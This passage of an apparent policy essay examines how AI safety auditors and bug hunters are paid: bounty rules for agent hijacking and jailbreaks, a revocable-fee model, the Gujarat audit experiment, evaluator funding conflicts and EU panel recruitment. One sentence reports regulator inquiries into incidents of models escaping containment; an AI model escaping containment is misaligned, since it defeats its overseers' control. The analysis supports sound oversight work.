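By the time *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* appeared in 2026, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six reports, and its average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The most likely explanation, according to the essay, was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. But perhaps too few people knew of the program, or OpenAI was interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI does not publish which reports it rejects or why.

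The rules are unclear about how reliably a fault must work to qualify. OpenAI's announcement requires a hijacking of an AI agent to work at least half the time, while the programme's rules, as the essay quotes them, accept less reliable faults if the impact is high enough and the researcher can prove that they are not flukes. The essay argues that the 50% threshold is far too strict. An attacker can try repeatedly, and a method that works 10% of the time has about a 90% chance of working at least once in 22 tries. But OpenAI has a reason to set some threshold, because its engineers cannot easily fix a fault they cannot reproduce.

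Unclear criteria for accepting reports lower the value of a bounty, even if the developer is fair. A specialist who has a 10% chance of finding a fault, and thinks the developer will accept only half of valid reports, expects $125 a day rather than $250. Publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports would therefore make a bounty more attractive without raising the reward. A shared scale for scoring how serious a jailbreak is would also help. In July 2026 Anthropic said it was working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Quartz (2026).

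Criteria that depend on a judge's taste can suit a search for faults nobody has thought of. At a small contest in 2025, Gray Swan gave four prizes of $250 to whoever most impressed its judges. But few professionals would spend ten days trying to impress a panel, and loose criteria can attract many weak entries. OpenAI's 2022 contest for feedback on ChatGPT drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 250 hours. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of the entries gave OpenAI's researchers valuable new insight, mainly because of mistakes in the contest's design.

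Bounties also do little to reward slow work that may never produce a dramatic finding. Outside its listed categories, OpenAI considers paying for a flaw only if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Someone who spent a month establishing that a developer has too few staff to read its own safety alerts would have found an important problem, but would probably earn nothing because no engineer could fix it with a patch.

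### Why payment per fault distorts an audit

Payment per fault works best when both sides can easily check whether a fault is real. OpenAI can run a prompt and see whether the model answers five forbidden questions. An auditor's conclusion is harder to check because it also depends on what she did not find. If she reports that a developer's monitoring is adequate, readers need to know that she looked in the right places and would have noticed if the monitoring was inadequate.

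Suppose an auditor has 60 days left and earns $5,000 for every fault she reports. She could examine the records of how the developer monitors its most capable model, with a 10% chance of finding one very serious fault. Or she could test a chatbot's minor features and be confident of finding eight small ones. The first choice would earn her $500 on average and the second $40,000, though the public would learn much more from the first. Larger rewards for serious faults would narrow the gap, but the developer would have to price every kind of fault in advance, including kinds nobody has imagined yet.

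A tester paid by the find would also have a reason to report one weakness as five separate faults, and no reason to record that a safeguard worked. A tester paid by the hour can record failed attacks without losing pay. Claru tells applicants that unsuccessful attempts "still provide valuable negative evidence", and it has testers log each test in a structured format. A bounty with no winners gives much weaker evidence, because outsiders don't know how many people tried, how skilled they were or how long they spent.

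Contest organisers can learn more if they plant the faults themselves. In the DARPA final, the teams' tools found 54 of 70 planted flaws, so the organisers knew the tools had missed 16. Nobody can count the misses in a real AI model this way, so an auditor needs pay that does not fall when she spends a week confirming that something works. Audit rules normally forbid fees that depend on the conclusion. A developer can still run a bounty alongside an audit, and the auditor can use its results as evidence, provided she knows how many people tried and what the bounty's rules excluded.

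### A model of rewarding vigilance

*Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) models a government that cannot tell good auditors from bad and pays them for each unsafe company they catch. In the model, this drives out good auditing, even though good auditors should catch more. The paper recommends paying every auditor and taking the money back from those who miss unsafe behaviour.

In the model, an auditor first decides whether to invest in good methods. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example, and a poor one never does. The companies, which are racing one another, see which kind of auditor they have and then decide whether to develop AI safely. Unsafe companies move faster but risk disaster, and they have to slow down if an auditor catches them.

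This example assumes that being a good auditor costs 1 extra unit and that the government pays 1.2 units per company. The table below gives each auditor's profit. The formula for the revocable fee squares the detection rate, so an auditor who faces two unsafe rivals must in effect catch both.

| What companies do | Good auditor, paid per catch | Poor auditor, paid per catch | Good auditor, revocable fee | Poor auditor, revocable fee |
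|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act safely only if the auditor is good | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always act unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always act safely | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The first row explains the main result. A good auditor deters companies from taking risks, so she has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. She would earn more by dropping her expensive methods, but the companies would then go back to taking risks. Raising the bounty to 3 units would make good auditing profitable if companies were always unsafe, but she would again lose 1 unit once they responded to her by behaving safely. With the revocable fee, she earns 0.20 for deterring them, while a poor auditor has to give the money back.

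More generally, if a poor auditor catches unsafe companies with probability q, the revocable fee g must satisfy

g > 1 ÷ (1 − q²)

When q is zero, as in the main example, the fee only has to exceed the extra cost of good auditing.

Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers and occasionally try something new. Payment per catch had almost no effect on anyone's behaviour. Where companies would otherwise take risks that society would want them to avoid, the revocable fee led many auditors, though not all, to invest in good methods. Combining the two kinds of payment weakened this benefit. The revocable fee also slowed some companies down when the risks were too low to justify the delay, and a larger fee made this worse.

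The result doesn't count against ordinary bug bounties, because a developer that runs one wants to find its own faults, and a new model may have new ones for hunters to find. An audit, however, is partly meant to deter, and an auditor paid per find earns nothing for faults that a company avoided because it expected an audit.

The revocable fee depends on the strong assumption that the government learns of any unsafe behaviour an auditor missed. If it discovers only a quarter of such failures, an auditor who does poor work keeps the fee three-quarters of the time, and the fee must exceed 4 units rather than 1 before good auditing pays. A government that waits for a public disaster to reveal the failures may discover even fewer. By then the auditor may also have spent the fee and be unable to repay it, since evaluators often have little capital.

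The model also assumes that auditors never raise false alarms. In practice, an auditor who stands to lose her fee for missing something could protect herself by calling every company unsafe. The government would need to check the problems she reports as well as look for those she missed, which requires some of the expertise it hired her to provide. Companies in the model also can't shop around for a lenient auditor, because each company is matched with one.

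Bova and colleagues found that paying auditors had weaker benefits when there were only about 10 AI companies, though having only about 10 auditors made no difference. The frontier market may be closer to 10 companies than to 50.

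## Choosing who pays the auditor

In Bova and colleagues' model, a government pays the auditors and matches each one with a company. In most real audits, the company chooses and pays its own auditor and can replace her the next year. A generous fee may then attract a more capable auditor but also give her a strong reason to please the client.

### How a generous fee can soften a report

An expert gains f + v − r a day from an audit, where f is the fee, v is the personal value of the work to her, and r is the value of her best alternative. A higher fee increases the gain of everyone who would have accepted less. If the company chooses who does next year's audit, she risks losing this gain by writing an unwelcome report.

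Suppose each audit takes D days, she hopes to do N more for the same company, and a critical report raises her chance of losing the client by q. If she softens the report instead, there is a chance s that someone exposes her, which would cost her L. If she cares only about money, she reports honestly when

q × N × D × (f + v − r) ≤ s × L

Suppose the lowest fee an auditor would accept is $3,000 a day. She does a 75-day audit each year, hopes for five more, and thinks a critical report would raise her chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points. If she earns $3,500 a day, a critical report would cost her $75,000 on average, measured against her minimum fee. If she earns $5,000 a day, it would cost her $300,000. Softening the report would cost her $100,000 on average if she has a 10% chance of exposure and exposure would cost her $1 million. She would therefore report honestly at $3,500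 a day but soften the report at $5,000.

Most auditors also have a conscience, which the formula leaves out. But an auditor can soften a report without lying, by calling a serious failing "an area for improvement", or by mentioning it on page 60 and omitting it from the summary.

Whether a high fee encourages honesty depends largely on who decides if the auditor works again. If an independent body assigns the work, the company can no longer drop her, so q is zero, but the body can stop hiring her if it discovers that she hid something. With a 10% chance of discovery, she risks about $19,000 of future gains at $3,500 a day and $75,000 at $5,000, so the higher fee can make her more careful.

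### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants must hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Before the experiment, plants chose and paid their auditors, and often paid less than proper measurements would cost, so an auditor who accepted such a fee could profit only by skipping some of the work.

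The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the usual system and the other got a reformed one.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Whatever the two agreed | A fixed amount, enough to cover proper measurements |
| Back-checks | None that affected the auditor | A second team repeated a random sample of readings |
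| Bonuses | None | From the second year, more pay for more accurate readings |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, which are fine particles of soot and dust. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't.

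Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution follows a bell curve, a cut of that size would make the median plant cleaner than about 58% of plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of regulatory action once the regulator had accurate reports.

Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the reformed system. The reform therefore improved reporting by changing how existing auditors behaved, without needing to attract better ones. This is strong evidence that the usual arrangement corrupted competent auditors, but it does not show whether a higher fee would attract more competent ones.

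The experiment also doesn't show how the fee affected honesty. Random assignment, central payment, the fixed fee and the back-checks were all introduced together, so their effects can't be separated. The bonuses came a year later, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the back-checks were real. No group of plants paid the higher fee to auditors they chose themselves, which would be the closest case to a developer offering its auditor more money. Testing every combination of the first four changes would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, probably too few plants per group to give clear answers.

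AI audits also lack some of what made the Gujarat reform work. A second team can check a smokestack reading by repeating it, but two competent evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether a developer's monitoring is adequate. Random assignment also needs auditors who can replace one another, as people trained to sample smokestacks can, but a specialist in biological weapons can't take over a test for deception. A regulator could still choose at random among the two or three organisations qualified for each kind of test, which would at least stop the developer from picking the most lenient one.

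### Evaluators that refuse company money

METR gets most of its funding from donations. According to METR, its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and its supporters now include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR accepts no money from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* says it also turns down gifts made or directed by employees of frontier developers.

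CNBC (2026) reported that donors committed roughly $71 million to METR over six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The figures are not quite comparable, because donors may pay their commitments over several years.

METR needs a great deal of money because it competes with AI companies for staff. Its chief executive, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that judging developers' safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work for those developers. In autumn 2026, four METR researchers finished an 11-week stay at Anthropic to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones. At METR's top advertised salary, their time alone would have cost about $425,000. METR also assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, Tom's Guide reported. A university group or start-up that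 wanted to work unpaid would first have to find a donor.

Donors can pay enough to attract good staff, but finding donors takes time. Apollo Research (2024) reported that over six months it had hired five people and got its first choice for each post. It was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and its leaders spent a lot of their time on fundraising. Those leaders are presumably among the people a developer's critics would most want as auditors.

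Free audits also subsidize the companies. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) said that part of the grant would help companies and governments run tests. A foundation might reasonably ask why charity should pay for checks on businesses that could easily afford them. The usual answer is that a report is worth more when its subject did not pay for it, and the evidence from Gujarat partly supports this.

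### Criticism of METR and its reply

METR still depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models and for large amounts of free computing power. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also said that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with company staff.

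METR's study of Anthropic concluded that AI development at the company was going, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it would help competitors. Mother Jones reported that the redactions particularly frustrated people who already questioned whether METR could check a company whose cooperation it needs. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it.

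A METR staff member told Mother Jones that METR takes no money from AI developers and tries to be open about the terms of its investigations because it considers it extremely important to minimise pressure from professional, material or social connections. METR also said that none of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time, and that its updated policy would require anyone with a job offer like the co-author's to step aside.

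The reply deals well with fees but less well with careers. An evaluator can step aside after receiving a job offer, but one who only hopes for an offer has nothing to declare. Still, outsiders know about the offer, the shared offices and the friendships largely because METR disclosed them. A paid auditor with a confidential contract could have the same ties without disclosing them.

Some of the donors have ties to Anthropic. METR's funders include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest funder is Jaan Tallinn. Schmidt and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led. They may sincerely want tough evaluations, but a finding that badly damaged Anthropic could cost its investors money.

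Donors could also push an evaluator in the opposite direction. Many people give to METR because they fear losing control of AI, and they might give less if it kept finding nothing to worry about. Mother Jones observed that a small circle of non-profits concerned mainly with existential risk dominates the field. Soon after METR's report, OpenAI published its own research, which used a similar measure and found only a small speed-up. The two companies may differ, but a funder with no view on the answer would be useful.

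### Who funds OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI offers to pay everyone who assesses its models, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some assessors decline, and the others may receive cash, help with the cost of using the models, or both. Payment never depends on the results. In a 2025 questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI also said it had sometimes paid private consultants.

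This policy allows organisations without donors to take part, provided they are paid in cash. Free use of a model cuts an evaluator's computing bill but doesn't cover living costs such as a doctoral student's rent. The rule against results-based payment removes the most direct incentive to slant findings, but an assessor may still worry about getting the next contract. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with the policy make the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor may need permission to reveal its fee.

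The four organisations that OpenAI named as embedded assessors in November 2026 have different sources of funding. Apollo has relied on grants, including $2,178,700 recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI, and at METR's top salary the $2,178,700 would pay for about two teams of that size for four months. Apollo also promotes its monitoring tool, Watcher, on the website where it published *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit, is accepting no payment from OpenAI for itself or its staff, though OpenAI is covering its computing costs and providing devices and a temporary workspace.

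Goodfire has private investors, including OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which took part in a funding round in 2025. Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it for far more than any audit fee, but its owners have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI in case they change their minds.

| Assessor | Main source of money | Does OpenAI pay it for this work? | Other ties to developers |
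|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | No | Free use of several developers' models |
| Transluce | Non-profit funding | No, apart from computing, devices and workspace | A second assessment of OpenAI planned for 2027 |
| Apollo Research | Philanthropic grants | Unclear | Has worked with several developers |
| Goodfire | Private investors | Unclear | Anthropic is an investor; OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |

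Even assessors who refuse payment work on questions that OpenAI has agreed to. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones objected that the company could dictate different terms to each of them. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for every audit, partly so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. If someone else paid the assessors and set their questions, OpenAI's compliance with its own commitments would be an obvious subject to include.

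### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, directly. Employees of Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from "pooled or government sources", according to CNBC. It was also discussing trials with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own funds.

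A large consultancy can start quickly and does not need a donor. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Few non-profits could promise nearly as much. If every developer is to be audited yearly, organisations of this size will probably have to do some of the audits.

However, Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt Anthropic's models. If its evaluators found a fault alarming enough to deter those businesses, Accenture would lose sales whether or not Anthropic punished it. Paying Faculty from an independent fund would not remove this conflict. NPR reported that the two companies' press releases did not address the conflict.

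### Limits on income from one client

Accountants have long tried to stop audit firms from depending too heavily on one client. If a listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, their international ethics code requires public disclosure and an outside review of the audit. If this continues for five years, the firm must normally resign. The stricter British standard bars a firm from auditing a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of its fees.

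If an auditor's clients all pay equal fees, it needs at least seven clients to keep each one's share of its fees within a 15% limit, and ten for a 10% limit. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and one of those, NVIDIA, is mainly a chip maker. An auditor that worked only for these six would get 16.7% of its fees from each, which exceeds both limits. If two auditors split the six companies equally, each client would provide a third of its auditor's fees.

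Other income can bring the share down. If n developers each pay a fee F and the limit is c, the auditor needs other income of at least

F × (1 ÷ c − n)

If three developers each pay an audit firm $1 million, and no client may provide more than 15% of the firm's income, the firm needs about $3.7 million from other sources. Under a 10% limit, it needs $7 million. A young specialist firm may have no such income.

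A large consultancy can easily meet a limit on the share of its revenue that comes from the developer it audits. Accenture takes in roughly $70 billion a year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of its revenue. The limit would not count what Accenture earns by installing Anthropic's models for other businesses, because those businesses pay for the work. A strict limit could therefore exclude a small specialist whose only conflict of interest is its fee and admit a consultancy with a much larger commercial interest in the developer's success.

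Limits that apply to a whole firm can also miss pressure on the people doing the audit. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron mattered far more to the office and the partner responsible for it. For AI audits, a regulator could ask how much of both the firm's work and the lead auditor's own work comes from the developer.

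Donations would make the limits easier to meet if they counted as income. If METR had charged one developer $1 million in 2024, on top of its $13.6 million in contributions, the fee would have been about 7% of the total. If five developers had each paid that much, each would have been within a 10% limit, but together they would have provided 27% of METR's income. Although developers compete, they share an interest in mild standards for what counts as dangerous.

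### What AEF-1 asks for

Evaluators can rarely avoid every conflict of interest, so several have agreed to disclose theirs in a standard form. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes a voluntary standard called AEF-1 that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. According to NPR, the standard includes questions about the conditions of the work and the evaluator's conflicts of interest.

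An evaluator that falls short of the AEF-1 standard can still report how its work compares with it. SecureBio did so after testing OpenAI's Astra model in a fraction of the 20 business days that AEF-1 says are often needed, so readers could see how little time it had. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. It also plans to publish which requests for more access OpenAI approved or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

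Disclosure lets readers discount a report they have reason to distrust, but it cannot improve the report. A developer that dislikes the standard's questions can hire an evaluator that has not adopted it. Transluce can take disagreements about its terms to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so even its final appeal is to a body connected with the company. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial relationships, which would at least stop evaluators from winning work by revealing less.

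### Levies, public funds, insurers and customers

Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several contributors to their paper work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would benefit from such funding, though Anthropic says it favours pooled money too. The main alternatives differ in what the payer wants to find out and which auditors could take part.

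| Who pays | What the payer most wants to know | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|
| All developers, through a compulsory levy | Whatever the body running the fund decides | Any auditor the fund approves |
| Taxpayers, through a regulator | Whether the company breaks the law or endangers the public | Auditors that can handle public contracts and slow payment |
| Insurers | Whether the company will cause losses that the policy covers | Auditors that insurers already trust |
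| Customers | Whether the product is safe for their own use | Mostly commercial testing firms |

A levy makes the companies pay without letting any of them withhold the money from a particular auditor. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would charge a developer at Illinois's threshold of $500 million a year $500,000, about what Brundage and colleagues guess a basic audit would cost. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay $50 million, far more than its own audit would cost, and the surplus could pay for back-checks or training new auditors. The United States already funds its overseer of audit firms, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, through a levy on listed companies and brokers, although listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

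Voluntary pooling is easier to arrange but weaker. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined with philanthropists to create an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent research, including research into how to test the most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). $10 million would pay for at most ten audits at Brundage and colleagues' second level of assurance. The fund's managers would also know that a contributor that disliked an auditor's report could decline to contribute again.

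Public money avoids that problem but depends on politics. A government that wants its country to lead in AI may not welcome a report that would delay a national champion. Regulators also face the pay ceilings that make it hard for public institutes to hire, though they can sometimes pay a contractor more than they could pay an employee. Small non-profits may struggle with public tenders, which can take months of unpaid work to win.

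An insurer loses money when an audit misses a fault that leads to a claim, so it has a direct reason to want accurate audits. But it doesn't bear losses above the policy's limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost $10 billion, and the policy pays at most $100 million. The expected loss is $100 million for society but only $1 million for the insurer, so the insurer would spend no more than $1 million to remove the danger. Insurers may also refuse to cover the risk at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit cover from developers that sell to the state.

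Customers have the opposite problem, since each can wait for another to pay. If an audit costs $1 million and is worth $5,000 to each of 1,000 corporate customers, it is worth $5 million in total, but no customer would buy it alone. A government is a large enough customer to demand an audit as a condition of a contract, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Customers also care mainly about their own use of a product, but a model may put the public at risk before any customer has used it.

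California has begun with licensing. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI companies' safety, CNBC reported. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom devised the idea, argues that without government oversight these bodies could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping". With licensing, the government can revoke a dishonest verifier's licence, but a developer that can choose among licensed bodies may still choose the most lenient one.

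When British financial regulators want an outside expert to review a bank, they can appoint the expert themselves and charge the bank. The bank then can't choose someone agreeable or threaten to hire someone else next time. An AI regulator with the same power could also bring in evaluators that refuse company money. METR already accepts funding from the British government and a contract from the European AI Office, so it might accept a fee from a regulator. It would have to decide, though, whether a fee that the regulator later recovered from the developer still counted as company money.

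## Setting terms for an audit panel and checking who accepts

When a regulator appoints its own experts, developers can't pick a friendly auditor, but the regulator still has to find skilled people who will accept what a public body can pay. The European Union faced this problem in 2025 and 2026, when it recruited 60 independent experts to help enforce its AI Act. They mainly advise officials, though the European Commission can appoint one of them to evaluate a model on its behalf.

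### The EU's scientific panel

The panel supports the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI. The main terms below come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) and *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025).

| Term | What the rules provide |
|---|---|
| Size | 60 members, the legal maximum |
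| Length of service | Two years, renewable |
| Expertise | A PhD or equivalent experience, proven scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as model testing, misuse, cyberattacks or developers' own security |
| Nationality | At least four-fifths from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with one to three from each country if suitable candidates apply |
| Independence | No job or contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models |
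| Disclosure | A published declaration of jobs, consulting and research funding over the past five years, current investments and close relatives' relevant interests |
| Pay | Only for members who lead or contribute to a task that the AI Office has requested |

The Commission may appoint one leader and two contributors for each task, so it pays at most three of the 60 members for any one task. The others can claim travel costs for meetings but get no fee for attending or for commenting on drafts. Members can also vote by majority to warn the AI Office about a dangerous model. Such a warning may be the most valuable work the panel does, but the rules provide no fee for one that members prepare on their own initiative.

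The rules give no daily rate, but they refer to Article 237 of the EU's Financial Regulation. CINEA's *Experts* gives a maximum of €450 a day for experts that EU agency hires under the same article. The European Commission's *Contracts* also gives €450 as the general daily rate for outside experts, plus €168 a night for accommodation and €113 a day for meals and local travel. If the panel pays about the same, an expert would earn €9,000 for a 20-day task. The imaginary researcher who makes $1 million a year at an AI developer would earn that in less than three days, but it would be a welcome extra for a professor whose university keeps paying her salary.

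More than 1,000 people applied to the EU panel, about 17 for each seat, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), which has a professor on the panel. A spokesman for a Czech university with two members gave the same figure in Metro.cz's *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci*. The European Commission's announcement of the appointments, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), doesn't include the number of applicants or mention whether anyone turned down a seat. A new United Nations panel on AI drew even more applications, over 2,600 for 40 places, according to Capital FM's *UN chief submits list of individuals for AI scientific panel* (2026).

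Low pay evidently did not keep all the leading specialists off the EU panel. Seven of its 60 members contributed to Brundage and colleagues' paper on AI auditing, including Miles Brundage and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most members work at universities, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. However, a seat brings prestige and does not commit a member to much paid work. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026 and was still settling the scope of its initial work, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It will be more informative to see who agrees when the AI Office asks a member for a month of work.

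The panel also offers a way to get information without relying on a developer's goodwill. If a third of the members agree, the leader of a task can ask the AI Office to demand information from a developer, although the Office may refuse. Members have already contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment. A safety researcher might accept a much lower fee for work with this kind of access than for ordinary consulting.

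The conflict rules are strict about jobs and contracts but looser about shares, which members must declare and may sometimes keep. This spares former employees of AI developers the cost of a forced sale. The rules leave open whether a contract between a member's employer and a developer counts as a conflict. Brundage and colleagues' paper listed one panel member as affiliated with METR and another with Apollo Research, and both organisations have since agreed to assess OpenAI. The Commission can consider such ties when it assigns tasks.

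### Listing experts before naming a fee

The EU's open call drew more than 1,000 applications, but nobody can tell from them whether its terms put off better candidates, because people who read the call and did not apply left no record. To find out, a buyer needs to list qualified people before it announces a fee. If it makes the list afterwards, it will tend to leave out people it expects to refuse.

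A buyer should start its list from the tasks it needs done. "Risk assessment" is one of the EU's eight areas, but an authority on it may not be able to reconstruct a training run from a company's records. A buyer planning a panel of eight might need two people who can do that, two who can test for deception, and one each for biology, computer security, statistics and how organisations handle warnings. It can then look for people who have published good evaluations, found important faults or done similar work in a neighbouring field.

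Two people who compile lists separately can also estimate how many experts they have both missed. Suppose one lists 60 qualified people, the other lists 50, and 30 names appear on both. The first list then includes 60% of the names on the second. If it also includes 60% of the whole field, the field contains about 100 people (60 ÷ 0.6). The two lists together contain 80, so about 20 are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because well-known experts tend to appear on both lists.

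Next, raters should score everyone on the list using examples of their work, before anyone knows what they would charge. The buyer should also record who is ineligible and why, so that it doesn't later blame the fee for an exclusion that its own rules caused. In the EU's case, nationality rules may have excluded some strong candidates. The published list of members includes nationals of 29 of the 30 countries entitled to a seat, all except Liechtenstein. Seven countries, including Germany, have the maximum of three members, so no one else from those countries could have joined at any fee.

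Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament writing in a personal capacity, objected to these quotas in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* before the Commission chose the members. He doubted that every small country had an expert ready for this work. He also wrote that many of the best people have ties to industry, such as research grants or red-teaming contracts, and argued that a panel could include some of them if enough other members had no such ties.

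The buyer can then estimate each person's reservation fee, the lowest fee they would accept. Suppose a freelance security tester normally bills €1,200 a day but would take €300 less in return for the access. Her reservation fee is €900 a day. If joining a 20-day task would also lose her a €20,000 contract with a developer, it rises to €1,900 a day. The buyer can ask a few people about their usual rates and other commitments, but some may exaggerate what they need in the hope of raising the fee, and others may understate it to seem dedicated.

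### Comparing those who accept with those who decline

Every invitation should state the fee, the number of days, what the experts will see, what they may publish and who pays if a developer sues. The buyer should also appoint experts quickly. The Commission took eight and a half months after the application deadline to make its appointments, long enough for busy people to take other work.

When someone declines, the buyer should ask for the main reason and what single change would have led her to accept. Many people who say they are too busy at €450 a day would find the time at €1,500, so the buyer needs a fuller answer than "too busy". Somebody with no say in future appointments should collect the replies, since an expert who hopes for another invitation may not want to call the offer insulting. The buyer should also record non-replies separately from refusals, because some people who don't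 reply may not have seen the letter.

Suppose the buyer invites 60 people whom it has already rated, and 24 accept.

| Rating before the invitation | Invited | Accepted | Declined or did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Middle third | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Bottom third | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The buyer received 24 acceptances for eight seats, but only a fifth of the best candidates accepted, compared with three-fifths of the weakest. Without its list, the buyer would have seen only the total and thought the recruitment had gone well. If ability had nothing to do with acceptance, there would be only about a 2% chance of so few acceptances from the top third. Even if the buyer can recognise the four people from the top third who accepted and appoints them all, it has to fill the other four seats from the lower groups.

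This pattern shows that the terms put off the best candidates more than the rest, but not which term was responsible. The reasons people give for refusing can help identify it. If most of the 16 say they would come for twice the fee, pay is the likely cause. If most object to a ban on publication, a higher fee may be an expensive way to make up for it.

The Commission could make a similar comparison within its own panel by recording who volunteers for paid work and who declines, since it already consults members and lets them express interest before appointing them to a task. If the most accomplished members attend the meetings but regularly leave the long tasks to others, the panel's membership would be a poor guide to the quality of its work.

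### Why a fee trial needs so many experts

The most convincing way to measure the effect of a fee is to assign it at random. The buyer sends everyone on the list the same invitation, with one of two fees drawn at random for each person. It then compares the two groups by the share of all invitees who accept. Journals have run trials like this because they invite hundreds of referees a year.

If p and q are the acceptance rates at the two fees, the number of invitations needed at each fee is roughly

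n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The figure of 7.85 reflects two common standards. They allow a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and require an 80% chance of finding a real one. For a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60%, the formula gives

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385

A slightly more cautious version gives 388, so the buyer needs to send about 390 invitations at each fee, or 780 altogether. The field of frontier AI evaluation has only a few hundred full-time staff, and no buyer would want to invite them all for a single panel.

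With 60 people on the list and 30 invited at each fee, the buyer could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in acceptance from 50% to about 83%. A smaller trial could easily miss a rise of 20 points and show "no significant difference."

Finding out whether the higher fee attracts better experts takes even more people. Suppose 195 of 390 people accept the lower fee and 234 of 390 accept the higher one, and that everyone who would accept the lower fee would also accept the higher one. Everyone who accepts then takes a test with planted faults. If the 39 extra people find 60% of the faults and the rest find 40%, the average at the higher fee is only 43%, compared with 40% at the lower fee, because the extra people are a sixth of the group. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the buyer would need to send more than 1,000 invitations at each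 fee to detect that difference reliably.

Experts in a small field also talk to one another, so someone offered €450 may refuse because she has heard that a colleague was offered €900. She would have accepted if everyone had been offered €450. Her refusal would make the higher fee look more effective than it is.

### Smaller tests of a fee

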